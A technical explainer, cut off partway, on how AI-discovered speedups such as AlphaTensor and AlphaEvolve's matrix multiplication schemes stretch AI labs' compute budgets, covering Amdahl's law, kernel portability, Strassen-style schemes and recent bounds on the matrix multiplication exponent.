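# How AI-discovered algorithms and chip designs spread between competing AI labs

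## What a lab's compute budget buys and how a speedup stretches it

AI systems can now improve some of the hardware and software that AI runs on. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, found ways to multiply certain matrices with fewer multiplications, and AlphaChip arranges the component blocks of Google's AI chips. Other systems write faster low-level code or propose cheaper ways to train a model. Each discovery lets an AI lab do more with the computers it already has. If the lab publishes the discovery, or a competitor makes it independently, the competitor may also be able to do more with its computers.

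A lab's compute budget is the amount of computing work it can afford in a given period. Labs use it for training, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to fit large amounts of data. They also use it for experiments and for inference, which means running finished models for users. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference.

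### From a researcher's code to the silicon

Most of this work is matrix multiplication. A neural network keeps its parameters in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. To process text, the computer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, stacks the lists into a second matrix and multiplies the two. For B tokens and a weight matrix of D rows and F columns, this takes about BDF multiplications and as many additions, for a total of 2BDF operations, or two per parameter per token. In training, the computer must also work out how to change the parameters, which takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size. A common rule of thumb is therefore that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations.

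AI chips are built around matrix multiplication. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) as a core that specializes in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. Graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, do the same job with a more complicated design. Matrix multiplication suits these chips because the number of operations grows faster than the amount of data. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers, so the chip can use each number many times once it has fetched it. Adding two lists of numbers uses each number only once.

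Faster arithmetic speeds up a computation only if the chip's memory can supply data quickly enough. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. It must do nearly 300 operations for every byte it reads, or its arithmetic units sit idle some of the time. Engineers call work above that ratio compute-bound and work below it communication-bound.

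Several layers of software stand between the researcher and the chip. The researcher writes a model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which provides matrix products and similar operations as ready-made commands. A compiler translates that code into instructions for a particular chip, often merging neighbouring operations so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back. The heaviest operations run as kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation and that engineers often write and tune by hand. A scheduler assigns the data centre's chips to jobs and sets when each job runs. Fitting the jobs together is difficult because a large training job cannot start until all the chips it needs are free.

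### The four factors of effective compute

Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and software. For a period of fixed length, it has four factors:

effective compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of time in useful work × algorithmic efficiency

A hypothetical lab has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips deliver 40% of that peak as useful work, the lab performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ in ninety days. By the rule of thumb above, this would train a model of 500 billion parameters on roughly 100 trillion tokens. If a researcher then finds a training method that reaches the same capability with half the operations, the same chips can achieve in ninety days what would previously have taken 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

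*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same chain in terms of money. Hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. An improvement at either step raises the performance a given investment can achieve.

Different kinds of discovery improve different terms in the formula. A better circuit or floorplan (the placement of a chip's blocks on the silicon) raises the speed per chip, or lowers the cost per chip so that the same money buys more of them. Faster kernels and better scheduling raise the share of time chips spend on useful work. Training methods that need less compute raise algorithmic efficiency, and so does a new multiplication scheme, which computes the same matrix product with fewer multiplications.

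Labs differ widely in the share of time they put to use. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. It divides the operations that the model's observed progress requires, at about six per parameter per token, by the number the chips could have performed at their peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises aiming above 40% in training. It attributes much of the loss to traffic between chips and to chips that stand idle while others finish their stage of the work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% once the slow steps after restarts count. The two figures concern different models and hardware, so no one can assume that the whole gap is recoverable. Still, a lab that went from 20% to 40% would gain as much as if it had doubled its chips. (Because MFU uses a standard count of operations, a multiplication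 scheme that skipped some of them would show up as higher utilization. Entering the gain under algorithmic efficiency too would count it twice.)

Google's engineers break the share down further. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, multiply three fractions:

- how much of the fleet's time goes to jobs that have all the chips they need
- how much of that time the jobs spend making progress that they keep
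- how close the running program comes to its ideal speed

In Google's TPU fleet for internal work, the first fraction, which measures scheduling, was already above 95% for jobs of every size, so perfect scheduling could have added at most about 5%. A program running at half its ideal speed could still become up to twice as fast.

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest factor to estimate, since the same improvement can be worth more to a lab with more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to figures in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Those runs are tiny by the standards of a large lab, and it is uncertain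 how far the trend continues.

### Amdahl's law

A discovery usually speeds up one part of a job. A short calculation called Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole job. It is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967.

Suppose a training run takes time T, and one part of it takes a fraction f of that time. An engineer makes this part run s times faster. It used to take fT and now takes fT/s, while everything else still takes (1 − f)T. The new total is (1 − f)T + fT/s, so the run has become shorter by

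fT − fT/s = f(1 − 1/s) × T.

If part of a run takes a fraction f of the total time and is sped up by a factor of s, the speedup of the whole run, its old time divided by its new time, is 1/(1 − f(1 − 1/s)). The fraction of the old time saved never exceeds f, however large s becomes.

In a hypothetical 100-day run, a kernel takes up 5% of the time. A new version that runs 1.25 times as fast would save 0.05 × (1 − 1/1.25) = 0.01 of the run, or one day. If the kernel took no time at all, the saving would still be only five days. The same speedup in a part that takes up 60% of the run would save twelve days.

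| Part's share of the running time (f) | Saving if the part runs 1.25× faster | Saving if it runs 2× faster | Most that any speedup can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 12% | 30% | 60% |

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a 23% speedup of one kernel cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 1%.

For anything that improves matrix multiplication, f is close to 1 when calculated on paper, but it can be lower when measured. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) calculates that matrix products take more than 99% of the computing time in a training step of LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed a layer of BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model, on the GPUs of the day.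 Matrix products made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. Most of the remaining time went to operations that do little arithmetic but move a lot of data. Doubling the speed of matrix products would cut the time by almost half in the LLaMA calculation and by about 30% in the BERT measurement. BERT's figures are old, and larger models tend to spend more of their time on matrix products, but the share of arithmetic is still a poor guide to the share of time.

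The limit also applies within a single kernel. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) compares two Nvidia chips on attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. The newer chip, the B300, does low-precision arithmetic faster and computes exponentials twice as fast per core. But its on-chip memory for intermediate results is no larger, and the attention loop as a whole did not run 1.5 times faster. In one test on long inputs, the B300 was slightly slower than its predecessor (2,945 versus 2,998 trillion operations a second), though it also had slightly fewer cores.

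Across a whole company, f is smaller still. If half of a lab's chips serve users, a discovery that helps only research and training can affect at most the other half. Cutting the compute needed for that half's work by 12% would free 6% of the lab's chips.

For the invented lab with 100,000 chips, a 1% cut in running time is equivalent to adding about a thousand chips. The saving looks smaller compared with the pace of the field. Epoch AI guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. A 1% saving equals about a day and a half of ordinary progress at the tenfold rate, or about five days at the twofold rate.

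### Leaders, followers and what a follower can use

The leader is the lab with the most capable AI at a given time, even if another lab uses more chips, and a follower is any lab behind it. Chip counts still show how large an efficiency gain must be to change the order. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. To match OpenAI's effective compute through efficiency alone, SpaceXAI would have needed a 2.8-fold advantage, or about a hundred separate 1% savings that OpenAI lacked.

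Some efficiency gains spread across the field, while others stay inside one firm. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the two in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimate that shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over that period. They also find that, relative to small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. These company figures include the effects of better data and of learning from stronger models, so algorithms and code can explain only part of them.

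An AI-specific speedup is a discovery that lowers the cost of training or running AI models in practice. General science means results whose main value lies outside AI development, such as in mathematics, medicine or materials research. One system can produce both. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's kernel, and it also produced a general science result, an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central one in eleven dimensions. A new multiplication scheme is harder to classify because it is a mathematical result that becomes an AI-specific speedup only if someone can turn it into code that runs faster than the existing kernels.

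How much a follower gains from a published find also depends on how closely the find is tied to where it was made. The finds can be ranked from most to least portable.

| Rung | Example | What a follower must do to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical identity | A scheme for multiplying small matrices | Write code in which it saves time |
| Algorithm | A cheaper training method | Implement it and check the gain at its own scale |
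| Kernel for one chip | Attention code for one Nvidia model | Use the same chip, or redesign and retune the code |
| Layout of one chip | The floorplan of a TPU | Buy or rent the chip |
| Setting for one company's workload | A scheduling rule fitted to one fleet's mix of jobs | Fit a new rule to its own jobs |

How portable an improvement is doesn't determine how much time it saves. A mathematical identity holds on every computer but may not save time on any of them, while a setting that suits only one company may save that company a great deal.

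Kernels lose much of their value when they are moved to a different chip. *MpFA* (2026) notes that attention kernels for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell GPUs cannot fully exploit the data-centre chips of the same generation, which have an extra on-chip memory and a different instruction for matrix products. Even when the same code runs on two devices, it may need different settings on each. *GPU Goldmines* (2026) tested matrix-product kernels on consumer devices and found that settings chosen for one device achieved, on average, 77% of the best possible performance on another, and as little as 40% in the worst cases. Suppose a new kernel, with the best settings for a follower's chips, would run 1.25 times as fast as the follower's current kernel. With borrowed settings that achieve 77% of that performance, it would run at 0.96 times the current speed, so adopting it would slow the follower down.

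Retuning can recover some of that loss, and it takes little compute compared with a training run. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025) describes a program that searched for the best settings of an attention kernel on each type of GPU, for up to 24 hours per platform. Redesigning a kernel for a different memory system takes engineers, or an AI system that can do their work. Google DeepMind (2026) says it now offers AlphaEvolve to businesses with Google Cloud, so a company can also buy a tool to search for its own improvements.

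A follower can use Amdahl's law to calculate how much each of these finds, once published, would stretch its compute budget, but it has to use its own f and s. A kernel that runs 1.25 times faster saves 12% of total compute time for a leader that spends 60% of its time in that kernel. A follower with the same chips that spends 20% of its time there saves 4%, and a follower whose chips cannot run the code saves nothing until it has written its own version.

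## Matrix multiplication schemes found by AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, so a method that uses fewer operations could speed up nearly everything an AI lab does. The ordinary method for two 2 by 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four numbers in the result. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve search for methods of this kind, called multiplication schemes, for somewhat larger matrices.

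### Strassen's scheme

Let a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁ and a₂₂ be the entries of the first matrix, with b for the second matrix and c for the product. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, write Strassen's seven multiplications as follows:

- p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
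- p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Additions and subtractions then give the result:

- c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇
- c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅
- c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄
- c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆

For example, p₃ + p₅ equals a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the correct value of c₁₂.

Strassen's scheme saves one multiplication but takes 18 additions where the ordinary method takes four. This is not worthwhile for single numbers, but it is when the entries are large matrices. The same formulas work on an n by n matrix cut into four blocks because they never swap the order of two factors, which matters because AB and BA usually differ for matrices. Multiplying two m by m blocks takes about 2m³ operations, while adding them takes only m². By a plain count of operations, the saved block product outweighs the 14 extra additions once the blocks have eight or more rows.

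Applying the scheme recursively to each of the seven block products takes 7ᵏ multiplications after k rounds, instead of 8ᵏ. For n by n matrices with n = 2ᵏ, this is about n^2.8074 multiplications instead of n³, since log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8074. In general, a scheme that multiplies m by m matrices with R multiplications gives an exponent of log R / log m when applied recursively.

### Schemes as sums of simple tensors

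A computer search needs a precise target. For 2 by 2 matrices, the target is a 4 by 4 by 4 table of numbers, called a tensor. The entries of the first matrix run along one edge, those of the second matrix along another, and those of the product along the third. A cell holds 1 if the product of its two input entries is a term in its output entry, and 0 otherwise. For example, the cell for a₁₂, b₂₂ and c₁₂ holds a 1. The tensor has eight ones, one for each multiplication in the ordinary method.

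Every multiplication in a scheme also fills a cube. Strassen's p₅ multiplies (a₁₁ + a₁₂) by b₂₂, and the scheme subtracts the result from c₁₁ and adds it to c₁₂. Three lists of weights record this: u = (1, 1, 0, 0) for the first matrix, v = (0, 0, 0, 1) for the second and w = (−1, 1, 0, 0) for the output. Cell (i, j, k) contains uᵢvⱼwₖ, so four cells are nonzero. Of these, only the cell for a₁₂, b₂₂ and c₁₂ matches the target. The other three are errors that other products must cancel. For instance, p₅ puts 1 in the cell for a₁₁, b₂₂ and c₁₂, and p₃ cancels it with −1.

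A scheme with R multiplications is correct if its R cubes, which mathematicians call rank-one terms, add up to the target tensor. The smallest possible R is the tensor's rank. A computer can quickly find the rank of an ordinary two-dimensional matrix, but for three-dimensional tensors the problem is NP-hard, so no one knows a method that stays fast as the tensors grow. Even for 3 by 3 matrices, the best known scheme has 23 multiplications, and no one knows whether that is the minimum.

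### AlphaTensor

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, October 2022) turned the search into a single-player game. The board is the target tensor. At each move the player chooses the lists u, v and w, and the program subtracts the resulting rank-one term from the board. When only zeros remain, the moves form a correct scheme with one multiplication per move. Each move earns a reward of −1, so the shortest scheme has the highest score. A player who reaches the move limit with nonzero entries on the board loses further points, based on an upper bound on the number of terms still needed to clear it.

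AlphaTensor, the player, builds on AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go. Its neural network takes the board as input, proposes moves and estimates the final score, and a tree search explores sequences of these moves. In most interesting cases, the player has more than 10¹² possible moves at each step, compared with hundreds in Go, even though the researchers allowed only a few small whole numbers, such as −2 to 2, in the lists.

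The researchers made training easier in two ways. Splitting a tensor into terms is hard but adding up random terms is easy, so they generated 5 million tensors with known solutions for the network to imitate. They also restated the target in about 100,000 coordinate systems and let AlphaTensor play in all of them, since a solution in any one converts back to the original. Training took about a week.

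AlphaTensor cut the number of multiplications for a 4 by 5 matrix times a 5 by 5 matrix from 80 to 76. (The ordinary method takes 100.) For two 4 by 4 matrices, using Strassen's scheme twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47. But that scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, so two equal errors cancel instead of adding up. Neural networks use ordinary arithmetic, for which AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 different schemes with 49 multiplications but none with fewer.

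Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether such schemes save time. They added the measured running time to AlphaTensor's reward and ran separate searches for Nvidia's V100 GPU and Google's TPU v2. The test multiplied two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, each split into 16 blocks of 2,048 by 2,048. It applied the scheme once and left the block products to the chip's usual software. The tuned schemes were faster than the standard routine on the same chip (for the GPU, Nvidia's cuBLAS library) by a median of about 8.5% on the V100 and 10.3% on the TPU.

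These schemes use 49 block products instead of 64. If only block products took time, the schemes would run 64/49, or about 1.31, times as fast. In practice they achieved roughly a third of that gain. The tuned schemes contained more additions than two rounds of Strassen but ran faster because the compiler could merge the additions into fewer steps. A scheme tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

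### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from 2025, searches for programs rather than moves in a game. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version of it. Google DeepMind describes a loop that then runs without human help:

1. A controller picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with some other programs as inspiration.
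2. It puts them into a prompt with instructions, and usually with their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits, each naming a piece of code and its replacement.
4. The controller applies the edits to the parent, which gives a new program.
5. Evaluators run the new program and score it. They can start with easy tests, so that poor candidates drop out before using much compute.
6. The program and its scores go into the database, where they can serve as material for later prompts.

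The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. Its database keeps a variety of programs, not just the highest-scoring ones, because a weaker program may contain an idea that proves useful later. Automatic scoring filters out the models' mistakes, but it also restricts AlphaEvolve to problems where a computer can grade the answer.

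AlphaEvolve searched for matrix multiplication schemes by rewriting a search program, rather than by having its models write schemes directly. The researchers started it with a standard program that fills the lists u, v and w with random numbers, measures how far the terms are from the target and adjusts the numbers to reduce the gap. A rewritten version scored well if it reached a correct scheme with few multiplications, and if it did so from many random starts. The evaluator rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number before checking the scheme, so that an approximate solution could not pass for an exact one.

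One series of 15 edits changed much of the program. It added random noise to help the search escape dead ends, and a penalty that pushed the numbers in the scheme towards whole numbers or half-integers. The evolved programs improved on the best known schemes for 14 matrix sizes. For 4 by 4 matrices, they found a scheme with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers.

### What the 48th multiplication is worth

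Replacing 49 multiplications with 48 saves 1/49, or about 2%, each time the scheme is used. The saving compounds when the scheme is applied recursively, and the exponent falls from 2.8074 to 2.7925. For matrices with 1,024 rows, five rounds of the scheme reach all the way down to single numbers and use about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. In practice programmers stop after one or two rounds, because the additions cost too much on small blocks. (Even the new exponent is well above 9/4, the lowest possible value according to a preprint that OpenAI released in November 2026. The preprint came with a partial machine-checked proof, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.)

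AlphaEvolve's original scheme does not help with the real numbers in a neural network. Its sums turn real inputs into complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. If all 48 products involved two complex numbers, the scheme would need at least 144 real multiplications, more than twice the ordinary method's 64.

The white paper also notes that older methods use fewer than 49 multiplications but cannot be applied recursively. cp4space (2022), a mathematics blog, mentions one by Shmuel Winograd that takes 48. It rests on the identity

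x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each of the 16 output entries is a sum of four products, which this identity computes with two new multiplications, or 32 in all. The x₁x₂ terms depend only on a row of the first matrix and the y₁y₂ terms only on a column of the second, so every entry in the same row or column can reuse them. Computing them takes another 8 + 8 multiplications, for a total of 48. But expanding the right-hand side gives y₂x₂ where the left has x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so the method fails when the entries are blocks. AI chips need a method that works on blocks, so Winograd's 48-multiplication method can't replace AlphaEvolve's there.

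### What outsiders did next

Google DeepMind published the schemes in full, so that anyone could check, use or improve them. Within about a week of AlphaTensor's publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had used its scheme for 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2 as a starting point and reduced the number of multiplications from 96 to 95.

Kauers and Moosbauer went on to develop a search method based on small changes called flips. If two terms share the list u, a flip replaces them as follows, where ⊗ combines three lists into a cube:

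u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w)

A flip doesn't change the number of terms, but after enough flips two terms may share two of their three lists. They then merge into one, which saves a multiplication. This kind of search is much simpler than AlphaTensor, and a published scheme is a good starting point for it.

AlphaEvolve's scheme took outsiders about a month to improve. In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, gave a version that uses only rational numbers. They relied on the fact that, for any invertible matrices X, Y and Z,

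(XAY⁻¹)(YBZ⁻¹) = X(AB)Z⁻¹.

A scheme for the product on the left therefore gives a scheme for AB with the same number of multiplications and different weights in the sums. The three mathematicians used the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's scheme and some educated guesses to find X, Y and Z that remove the complex weights. Their version works for any numbers that can be halved, including the real numbers in a neural network.

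In February 2026, Moran and colleagues replaced the guesswork with a general procedure for finding a real scheme equivalent to a complex one. For each term of the complex scheme, they multiply its three weight lists, written as matrices, to form a matrix M. An equivalent real scheme can exist only if a single matrix S satisfies SM = M̄S for every M and SS̄ = I, where the bar means replacing i with −i and I is the identity matrix. If such an S exists, solving further linear equations usually gives the real scheme. The procedure recovers the rational 48-multiplication scheme. It also shows that no equivalent of AlphaEvolve's scheme uses only whole numbers, so AlphaTensor could not have found it with whole-number moves.

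Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as the first method to find a 48-multiplication scheme for complex matrices. However, Dumas and colleagues point out that Igor Kaporin had already announced a similar result, which a journal published in November 2024, half a year before the AlphaEvolve white paper. The two schemes differ, as Moran and colleagues prove that AlphaEvolve's has an equivalent over the real numbers and Kaporin's does not. Kaporin used nonlinear least squares, a long-established numerical technique. If DeepMind had kept AlphaEvolve's result secret, others would still have had a 48-multiplication scheme, but not the one that converts to real numbers.

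| Scheme for 4 by 4 matrices | Multiplications | Where it works | Exponent when applied recursively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 64 | All numbers | 3 |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | All numbers | 2.8074 |
| Winograd | 48 | Numbers, but not blocks | Not possible |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Modulo 2 only | 2.7773 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers | 2.7925 |
| Dumas and colleagues | 48 | Numbers that can be halved | 2.7925 |

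Later work has reduced the rational scheme's operation count and rounding errors. The scheme originally needed 304 additions and 49 multiplications by simple constants such as 2 or ½, a total of 353 extra operations. By July 2026, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) put that total at 230 in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*. The new variant in the same paper, first released in March, needs 284 but makes smaller rounding errors. Two rounds of Strassen need the equivalent of 198 additions on blocks of the same size, so either version of the 48-multiplication scheme saves one multiplication but needs dozens more of the other operations.

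### The search for 47

No one has published a scheme that multiplies 4×4 real or complex matrices with 47 multiplications. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of an online catalogue, still gave 48 as the lowest known number in November 2026. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 47 as an unsolved problem for AI systems and says few people believe 48 is the minimum. Going from 48 to 47 would save another 2% of multiplications per use.

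Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, studied one scheme from a family that other mathematicians had derived from the rational version. He checked all 1,128 pairs of its terms and found that no two share a list, even up to scaling. The method of Kauers and Moosbauer therefore cannot make a flip unless it first lengthens the scheme. Agarwal also proved that any shorter scheme must differ from this one in at least 13 of its 48 terms, so small changes will not be enough to reach 47. A 47-term scheme that differs by that much may still exist.

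### Obstacles on AI chips

No leading AI lab appears to have said publicly that it trains its models with Strassen-like schemes. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time came from tuning an existing kernel, not from the 48-multiplication scheme. Moran and colleagues write that fast schemes are often slower in practice than the ordinary method.

Matrix additions take few operations compared with multiplications, but they move a lot of data to and from memory. One round of Strassen's algorithm on two n by n matrices of 16-bit numbers saves one block product, which avoids n³/4 operations. But if an H100 runs each of the 18 block additions as a separate step, it must read two blocks and write one each time, moving 27n² bytes in total. At the H100's peak rates, the scheme then saves time only if n is above about 32,000. Computing all the sums on each matrix in a single pass lowers the threshold to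 about 17,000. A kernel can lower it further by computing the sums on the chip as it fetches the blocks, without writing them to memory, but such kernels are harder to write and must be tuned to each chip.

The problem has grown since AlphaTensor's tests. The V100 could do at most about 140 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory, and the H100 can do nearly 300. Trading multiplications for additions helps less when a chip's arithmetic is faster relative to its memory. Labs also divide large weight matrices among many chips, which leaves each chip with smaller products to compute.

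Rounding is another difficulty. Strassen's scheme creates large intermediate numbers that should cancel, and rounding can spoil the cancellation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, with a₁₁ = b₂₂ = 100 and a₁₂ = b₁₂ = 0.1. The ordinary method correctly gives c₁₂ = 10 + 10 = 20. In Strassen's scheme, p₃ = 100 × (0.1 − 100) = −9,990. The sum 100 + 0.1 in p₅ rounds to 100, so p₅ = 100 × 100 = 10,000. Adding p₃ and p₅ gives 10 instead of 20.

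Other schemes can be more or less accurate than Strassen's. Dumas and colleagues calculate how upper bounds on the rounding error grow with matrix size n. Relative to the square root of the sum of the inputs' squared entries, the bound grows as n^2.335 for their 2026 variant, n^2.628 for the earlier rational scheme and n^2.772 for Strassen's. Relative to the largest input entry, Strassen's bound is slightly better than the new variant's. In tests on random matrices, the new variant was almost always the most accurate of the fast schemes compared.

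AI labs have moved towards formats with fewer digits, which leave less room for such errors. Many now use 8-bit numbers for part of their work, and the newest chips support 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. The sum of two such numbers often does not fit in the same format, so the chip must round it or switch to a wider format. On an H100, going from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic halves the peak speed, which far outweighs the benefit of saving one multiplication in eight. Researchers are working on this problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) deals with fast schemes in low precision, and it cites a study in which Shuxiao Xie and colleagues choose a scheme's coefficients for 8-bit numbers and measure the resulting error.

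The ordinary method also suits the chips better. Their matrix units multiply numbers and add each product to a running total in one step, following a fixed pattern. A Strassen-like scheme needs extra additions before and after this step, usually on slower general-purpose units. A chipmaker could instead build the scheme into the hardware. Napoli (2026), in *AlphaEvolve-Based Rank-48 Algorithm for 4×4 Real-Valued Matrix Multiplication*, designed such a circuit for the rational 48 scheme and compared it with one for the ordinary method. The ordinary circuit was faster and used less power. The 48 scheme needed less hardware only for inputs of more than about 40 bits, because multipliers grow much faster than adders as numbers get longer. AI usually uses 16 bits or fewer.

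A recent result from ETH Zurich shows how little the number of multiplications can matter to speed. According to GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026), researchers there replaced one large high-precision matrix product with dozens of products of 4-bit numbers. On Nvidia's B300, this was up to 83 times as fast as the chip's own high-precision routine, because the B300 has much more hardware for 4-bit arithmetic than for high-precision arithmetic. The method helps scientific computing more than AI training, which already uses low precision.

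Researchers are still developing practical versions of Strassen's method. *FalconGEMM* (2026) reports matrix products that exceed the hardware's peak speed. This is possible because such figures count every operation in the ordinary method, including those the scheme skips. The paper also cites StraGCN, a 2025 system that uses Strassen's method to train graph convolutional networks, which are neural networks for data about connected items. If a kernel of this kind made a lab's matrix products 1.1 times as fast, and those products took 60% of its training time, total training time would fall by about 5%.

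## Proofs about the fastest possible matrix multiplication and Fourier transform

Strassen's scheme and AlphaEvolve's are particular methods, but mathematicians have also asked for more than fifty years how fast any method could multiply very large matrices. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the smallest power for which two n by n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations. Methods can get as close to this exponent as one likes, but may not reach it. In August 2026, researchers using AlphaEvolve lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. By the end of November, OpenAI's AI had proved that ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. The proof answers a central question in the theory of algorithms but does not make any chip faster.

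### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound on ω usually comes from a method. Strassen's scheme, for instance, proves that ω is at most 2.8074. A lower bound requires a proof that no method, including any still undiscovered, can do better than that bound.

Any method has to produce n² outputs, so ω is at least 2. Before November 2026, no one had proved a higher lower bound. According to Maier, the best results only raised the constant in front of n². Markus Bläser, for example, proved that about 2.5n² multiplications are necessary, which still only shows that ω is at least 2. Many researchers expected ω to be exactly 2, which would mean that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write them down.

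### Small steps with the laser method

For about 40 years, every improvement in the upper bound relied on Strassen's laser method. It starts from a calculation that needs few multiplications and contains many overlapping matrix products. Mathematicians repeat this calculation many times and discard parts of it until only separate matrix products remain. The resulting bound on the exponent depends on how much is left. Between 1990 and 2025, refinements of this method lowered the bound from 2.375477 to 2.371339.

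Choosing what to keep is an optimization problem. Any choice that satisfies certain constraints gives a valid upper bound, so a computer can search freely and check the best result at the end. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) rewrote the problem to run in parallel on modern hardware. This let them add a level of recursion, which raised the number of adjustable parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million. Gradient descent, the technique used to train neural networks, lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimization program, which lowered the bound by about 0.000065 more, or 40% of the total reduction of 0.000162. If constant factors are ignored, the new exponent saves only about 0.2% of the operations for matrices with a million rows.

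Outsiders soon lowered the bound slightly. On 6 October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) reached 2.37115924 with only 212,820 parameters. It also lists a public certificate for 2.371169353 from a contributor called BSD. The same day, OpenAI released a proof that made both records obsolete.

### The proof that ω is at most 9/4

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's release contained 372 mathematical results. One manuscript, dated 24 September, proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is below 2.258. Another, dated 2 October, proved that ω is at most 9/4.

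*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) traces the advance to a new way of handling a calculation that Strassen studied in the 1980s. The calculation consists of two small matrix products of size q that share a list of numbers. Done separately, the products take 2q multiplications. Strassen could do both with q + 1, with an error that can be made as small as desired. Merging them into one larger product would have given an exponent below 2.322, but they do not fit together because the shared numbers act as row labels in one and as column labels in the other. The laser method keeps the products apart and loses part of the saving in multiplications, so Strassen reached only 2.479.

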